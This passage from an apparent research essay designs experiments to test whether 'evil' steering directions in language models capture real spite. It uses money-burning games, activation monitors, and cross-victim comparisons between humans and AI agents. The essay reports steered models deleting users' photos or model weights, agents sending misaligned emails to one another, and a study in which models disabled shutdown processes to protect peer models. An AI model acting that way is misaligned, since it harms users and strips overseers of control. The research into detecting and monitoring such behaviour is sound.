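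Burning other players' money must also leave the burner with less. Zizzo and Oswald raised negative balances to zero, and about 30% of the burners ended up with a negative balance. Anyone who expected to go bankrupt could therefore burn without losing anything, although Zizzo and Oswald found no sign that this affected their results. A language model can't spend its points, so it may not care about losing them. Researchers should first check that it prefers 10 points to 9 when nobody else is affected.

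The most useful check is an offer to pay 1 point for nothing. Suppose that the probability of accepting an offer is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k* Δ*U*)),

where Δ*U* is the change in utility and *k* says how consistently the model follows its preferences. A selfish model with *k* = 5 will pay 1 to destroy 5 only 0.7% of the time. If steering reduces *k* to 0.5, it will do so 38% of the time, although its *θ* is still zero. This would look like a dramatic increase in malice. But the confused model will also pay 1 for nothing 38% of the time, while a spiteful one with *k* = 5 will almost never do so.

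### Estimating the spite weight

If *d* is the number of points destroyed, the same formula gives

log-odds of paying = −*kp* − *kθd* + *b*,

where *b* allows for a general tendency to accept offers. The researchers can fit this to the model's probabilities at many prices and amounts of damage. Dividing the coefficient for damage by the coefficient for price gives *θ*. For example, if each extra point of price reduces the log-odds by 5 and each extra point of damage raises them by 2, *θ* is 2/(−5) = −0.4. When the price has almost no effect, this ratio becomes unstable, and the researchers shouldn't report a spite weight.

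Researchers should estimate *θ* separately for choices where the model is behind and choices where it is ahead. The chooser in the table who dislikes inequality would have a *θ* of about −0.33 when behind and +0.33 when ahead, and averaging the two would give zero and hide both. A spiteful chooser would have a negative *θ* in both positions.

Adding a direction could produce several patterns:

| What increases with steering | Likeliest explanation |
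|---|---|
| Destroying only when it is free | Arbitrary choice, or a very small spite weight |
| Paying for nothing as often as paying to destroy | Confusion |
| Paying to destroy only from 10 against 15 | Envy |
| Paying to destroy only after the other player took points | Vindictiveness |
| Paying to destroy from 15 against 10, without a prior wrong and less often at higher prices | Spite, or a wish for a bigger lead |

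An evil direction that produced the last pattern would affect more than tone. If the impoliteness direction produced it too, evil and impoliteness would be connected inside the model. If the cruelty direction changed the choice of medical treatment but not the choices in the money games, it might represent a preference for causing pain that has little to do with payoffs.

### Predicting choices without steering

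A direction that makes a model spiteful when used for steering may still be a poor monitor. To test it as a monitor, researchers should record the projection of the unmodified activations onto the direction just before the model chooses, and check whether it predicts the choice. An ordinary assistant will probably refuse nearly every offer to destroy money, but the log-odds of accepting can still differ between a firm refusal and a narrow one, so researchers should predict the log-odds. They should also control for the price and the starting amounts, because otherwise a direction that only responds to a low price would appear to detect spite.

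Researchers could first use a prompt to create a known change in preferences. Gilg and colleagues did this with harmless tastes, such as by telling their models that they adored cheese. The preference vector's scores for tasks on the prompted subjects had a correlation of about 0.95 with the resulting changes in choice. Researchers could similarly tell a model how much it would give up to make somebody else lose 5 points. This test is easy because the direction might respond only to the words of the prompt, but a direction that failed it would be unlikely to work on anything subtler.

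A harder test would use copies of one model, each fine-tuned on different data, including insecure code, bad medical advice, a sadistic character's answers and several harmless datasets. The researchers would measure each model's average projection onto the "evil" direction on ordinary questions and estimate its *θ* from the games, without steering or a villain prompt. With ten models, the correlation between the two measures would need an absolute value above about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers should then repeat the calculation with the impoliteness direction. If it predicts *θ* equally well, labeling the first direction "evil" gives a developer no additional information.

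## Harm aimed at other AI agents

The standard rubric for evil mentions only human victims, so a direction built with it may or may not detect cruelty to another AI system.

The gap matters in practice because companies increasingly deploy AI agents that trade with each other for different owners. Li (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied such agents over 20 long runs. Nobody prompted them to misbehave, yet a classifier labelled 12.6% of their emails misaligned. Receiving a misaligned email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65, which would turn a 10% chance into about 15%. Low stock had a similar effect. Scarcity and retaliation can evidently make agents treat each other badly, so bad treatment alone is not a sign of malice.

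A developer monitoring one of these agents would want to know whether an evil direction still works when the victim is a machine. Steering experiments with economic games haven't shown whether it does. Sun and Zhang kept the other player anonymous and left games against identified humans and language models to future work.

### Three possible relations between victims

A model might represent malice in one way, whoever the victim is. It might have partly separate representations for human and AI victims, or two that have nothing in common. Suppose that malice towards humans consists of a shared part of length *s* and a part specific to humans of length *p*, at right angles to it. Malice towards AIs has the same shared part and its own specific part, also of length *p*. The cosine similarity between the two directions is then

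*s*² / (*s*² + *p*²).

The table shows what this implies for a developer who steers 4 units along the human direction.

| Relation | *s* | *p* | Cosine | Resulting shift along the AI direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general direction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Partly separate directions | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| No link | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the directions for malice towards humans and malice towards AIs had a cosine similarity of 0.5, a monitor on the human direction would also measure only half of any malice towards an AI. If the similarity were zero, the monitor would measure none of it, and steering along the human direction would affect malice towards an AI no more than steering along a random direction.

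Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to expect partly separate directions for harming AI agents and harming people. In tests by Li and colleagues, fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions closer to their training data, and a question about harming an AI agent is presumably further from bad medical advice than a question about harming a patient. Dubiński and colleagues studied misalignment that depended on cues in the prompt, and the victim's identity could be such a cue. However, neither group varied the victim in its experiments.

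### Deleting photos, another model and itself

The most relevant choices come from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which built a direction for pain from 200 sentences. Half described painful situations, including injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The others described fear, anger, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or nothing emotional. Every sentence ended with "I feel:". The researchers subtracted the average activation for the other sentences from the average for the painful ones, then removed the main directions along which the non-painful sentences varied.

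The resulting direction separated painful sentences from the others in all 25 models tested, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers steered the models with it on dull prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, the models described themselves as worthless or as failures but hardly ever mentioned bodily pain.

The researchers tested the choices of three Qwen 2.5 models. They first fine-tuned the models to stop replying that an AI has no feelings, but did not train them on the choice task. Each model read a short conversation with a user and had to name one of two buttons. In the first version, the harmful button also came with a promise to relieve the model's pain. Later versions dropped the promise, so the button only did harm. The table gives the share of choices in which the 32-billion-parameter model picked the harmful button.

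| Harmful button, and the alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete another model's weights, or do nothing | 0% | 21% | 10% | 44% | 58% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
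| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

With pain steering, the 72-billion-parameter model chose to delete the photos instead of doing nothing 51% of the time. This was the lowest rate with pain steering, and the highest was 94%. Without steering, the rates ranged from 0% to 5%.

Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that harm to the user, to another model and to the model itself all rise together. This is broadly right, but the effect was smallest for the other model. Pain steering exceeded random steering by 37 percentage points for the other model, 62 for the user's photos and 54 for the model's own weights. In the version with promised relief, the 32-billion-parameter model deleted another model almost as often as it deleted the photos (53.7% and 54.7%). Both comparisons are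 hard to interpret because photos and model weights are different kinds of loss. A model might treat human and AI victims as equally important and still rank one of these losses as worse.

The controls are also weakest for harm to another model. When the alternative was to do nothing, sadness caused nearly as much harm as pain. The two clearly differed only when the alternative was a lamp, and the researchers never offered that alternative with another model's weights. They also tried 100 more random directions. Without the promise of relief, at most 5 of the 100 matched pain in any comparison involving the user's photos or the model's own weights. They tested another model's weights only with the promise of relief, and roughly a quarter of the random directions did at least as much harm as pain in that test.

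### Why the choices don't show a preference for harm

Tagliabue and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter model which button would be "better" to press and which would be "worse". Without steering, it always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. With pain steering, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. The researchers don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm, because such a preference should have produced that last pair of answers at least sometimes.

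They suggest instead that steering makes the model give less weight to consequences. This probably isn't the whole explanation. A model that was merely indifferent to the photos should delete them rather than the spam folder about half the time, but the steered model did so 94% of the time. It seems to be drawn towards naming the harmful button. A general preference for making things happen doesn't explain this by itself, because pain steering made the model choose the lamp less often when the alternative was to do nothing.

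The choices also don't resemble general hostility. The steered model almost never sent the user a false answer, and it agreed with false claims less often than it did under random steering. It deleted itself as readily as it deleted the photos. Apart from the self-deletion, pressing a harmful button had no downside for the model, so the results don't measure a spite weight for any victim.

The effect required strong, precisely calibrated steering. At half the steering strength, most choices stayed close to normal. At one and a half times the strength, the model's choices depended on which button came first. The researchers also replayed 140 conversations in which a user insulted or belittled the model, this time without steering. Across 560 choices, the model never chose to delete the photos. The pain direction was active in these conversations, so its natural activity was not enough to cause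 the harm.

### A second look at the injected pain

In November, a follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), tested whether models can report pain that researchers add by steering. Ferrara steered three models, including Qwen2.5-32B, and asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. But a simple classifier reading the activations just before the answer could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, and several of the models learned to report the state after a little training. Asking a steered model why it harmed another agent would therefore probably be a poor test of malice. Models might be able to report an evil direction more easily than pain, but researchers would have to show this first.

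Ferrara also repeated the button task with and without the fine-tuning. Without it, the released Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos instead of turning on a lamp 80.2% of the time with pain steering and 29.2% with sadness steering. With the fine-tuning, the figures were 83.4% and 15.8%. So the fine-tuning can't be causing the effect, although it widens the gap between pain and sadness.

The order of the buttons mattered a great deal in the version with promised relief. Under pain steering without the fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos 92.1% of the time when that button came first and 15.8% when it came second. Ferrara concludes that much of the effect in this version is a shift towards the first option. The repeated task left out the button that deletes another model, so the result for an AI victim still depends on the original experiments.

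### Malicious models among other models

A search found no experiment in which a model steered along an evil direction, or one with emergent misalignment, had to choose between harming a human and harming an AI in the same way. Some researchers have instead given models malicious prompts and placed them among other models.

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model played five rounds of a game, talking before each decision. In some groups, all three had a neutral prompt. In others, one was neutral, one benevolent and one malicious. The malicious one was told to win by any means, ignore the others' wellbeing and lie if necessary. Across four models and more than 3,500 games, the neutral player answered personality questionnaires before and after playing. The table shows how its scores changed, on a scale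 from 0 to 1.

| Model | Psychopathy, all neutral | Psychopathy, mixed group | Agreeableness, all neutral | Agreeableness, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.17 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.09 | +0.16 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In two of the four models, a malicious companion made the neutral player's answers clearly worse. Repeating the neutral prompt at every turn made them even worse, raising Llama's psychopathy score by 0.46. Reminding the model of kind statements it had agreed with before the game limited the rise to 0.01.

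These figures measure the malicious player's influence but don't show its motives. Its prompt tells it to win no matter what, and in the prisoner's dilemma a player who betrays a cooperative opponent gets 5 points instead of 3, so the harm may be a means of winning rather than a goal in itself.

One of the games, the stag hunt, could give better evidence. Two players who cooperate get 4 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0, so defecting lowers the defector's payoff by 1 and the other player's by 4. With a spite weight *θ*, defecting against a cooperator is worthwhile only if *θ* is below −0.25. But the players decide at the same time, so a player may defect out of fear that the other will. Researchers could rule out this explanation by telling the model that the other player has already cooperated.

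*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) includes both AI and human victims, but the choices affecting them aren't equivalent. Four copies of one model need power to survive. Each can share resources fairly, give power to another copy, or take power in a forbidden way that harms humans. A model that helps the other copies and harms humans may prefer its own kind, or it may only prefer giving power over taking it.

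### Changing only the victim

A cleaner experiment keeps the act fixed and changes only the victim. Ferrara did this to test what the pain direction detects. He presented each of 20 insults and threats in three ways: addressed to the model, about to be said to a coworker, or said to the user by their partner. He compared each with neutral requests presented in the same way, which should cancel the effect of the setting.

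Which target raised the projection most depended on the layer. In the late layers of all three models, the same words raised the projection more when the target was human. In Qwen2.5-32B, harm to the model had the largest effect in 15 of 64 layers, mostly between layers 8 and 19. Studies that compare victims at a single layer could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they use different layers. The only AI target was the model itself, so the results may not apply to other AI victims.

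Cosines can understate how similarly two directions work as detectors. Ferrara's pain directions built from "I" sentences and from "he", "she" or "they" sentences had cosines of only 0.63 to 0.73. Yet the first-person direction separated third-person pain from the controls with a score of 0.93 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two victim directions with a cosine of 0.65 might likewise be almost interchangeable for monitoring.

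The closest precedent for studying choices uses human players. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants played a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent described as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. The opponent was always a language model, so any difference in how participants played must come from the description. But the description also changes what players expect their opponent to do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people pick numbers in a contest where the best choice depends on what everyone else picks. People picked lower numbers against language models than against humans, partly because they expected the models to reason well and cooperate. A language model told that it faces another AI may change its strategy for similar reasons, without caring any less about its opponent.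 This explanation doesn't apply when the victim has no move to make.

### When the model thinks an AI can't be harmed

Another difficulty remains even if the victim can't act. A model may believe that losing points, or even its weights, doesn't matter to an AI. Let *q* be how much the model thinks a loss matters to the victim, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Its utility is then

*U* = own payoff + *θq* × other's payoff,

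and its choices reveal only the product *θq*. The table shows the change in utility for two models that assume *q* = 1 for humans and *q* = 0.25 for AIs.

| Offer | Spiteful model (*θ* = −0.4) | Kind model (*θ* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 to destroy 5 of a human's points | +1 | −3 |
| Pay 1 to destroy 5 of an AI's points | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Gain 1 by destroying 5 of a human's points | +3 | −1 |
| Gain 1 by destroying 5 of an AI's points | +1.5 | +0.5 |

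The spiteful model pays to hurt humans but not AIs, so it appears malicious only towards humans. The kind model robs AIs but not humans, so it appears callous towards other AIs. Each model has the same *θ* for every victim, and only its belief differs.

Models could have learned either belief from human writing. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people routinely exclude AIs from the beings they think deserve moral concern, but still express some concern for their welfare. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral choices, includes a ranking that puts harm to humans and animals above harm to artificial agents. It also cites evidence that people hesitate to harm a machine that seems to respond to them, even when they know it isn't sentient.

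Models sometimes act as though other AIs can be harmed. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested took unauthorised steps to protect another model, such as disabling a shutdown process. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that one explanation may be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". This suggests that *q* is often above zero for AI victims, but *q* could be different in a points game, where much less is at stake.

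To separate malice from a belief that AIs have less to lose, researchers can tell the model how losing points would affect the victim. In one version, the victim needs the points to finish a project, and in the other, the project is already complete and the points will expire unused. Each version should be run with a human victim and with an AI victim. If the model destroys useful points more readily than useless ones and treats the two victims alike, it is responding to the effect of the loss rather than the type of victim. If the model treats the victims differently only when the consequences are left unstated, the difference probably comes from an assumption that AIs have less to lose.

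### A test across victims

The main experiment would offer the same payoffs with a person, an AI agent or an unidentified "participant" as the victim. The unidentified victim is worth including because the model may assume it is human, and the researchers can ask the model afterwards whether it did. The AI agent should have no owner, because destroying the budget of an agent that works for someone also harms that person. Whether the agent is a copy of the model may also matter. In Chang's games with three neutral players, Qwen's stated willingness to cooperate with its own copies rose by 0.07, but its willingness to cooperate with different AIs didn't change significantly.

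The researchers would then extract one direction for each victim, using instructions and questions that differ only in the victim. If the cruel answers share a hostile tone across victims, that tone will make the directions look more similar than the underlying malice is. The researchers should therefore remove the tone first, using polite and rude versions of the answers.

A cosine between two directions also needs a benchmark, since even two directions for the same victim won't match perfectly. The researchers can split the questions into halves and extract every direction twice. If the two human directions have a cosine of 0.8, the two AI directions also have 0.8, and the human and AI directions have 0.6, the corrected cosine is

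0.6 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.75.

The last step is cross-steering, which means steering the model with each of the three directions while it chooses for each of the three victims, for nine combinations in total. *The Pain Axis* shows that random directions aren't a sufficient control, so the experiment should also include pain and sadness directions. It should offer a harmless action as an alternative and ask both which option is better and which is worse.

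If steering with the human direction lowers the estimated *θq* about as much for AI victims as for human victims, the simplest explanation is one general direction. If each direction lowers it less for the other kind of victim, the two directions are partly separate. If the cosine between them is low but steering with either one works for both kinds of victim, a developer could suppress both kinds of malice with one direction but would still need to test whether that direction detects both.
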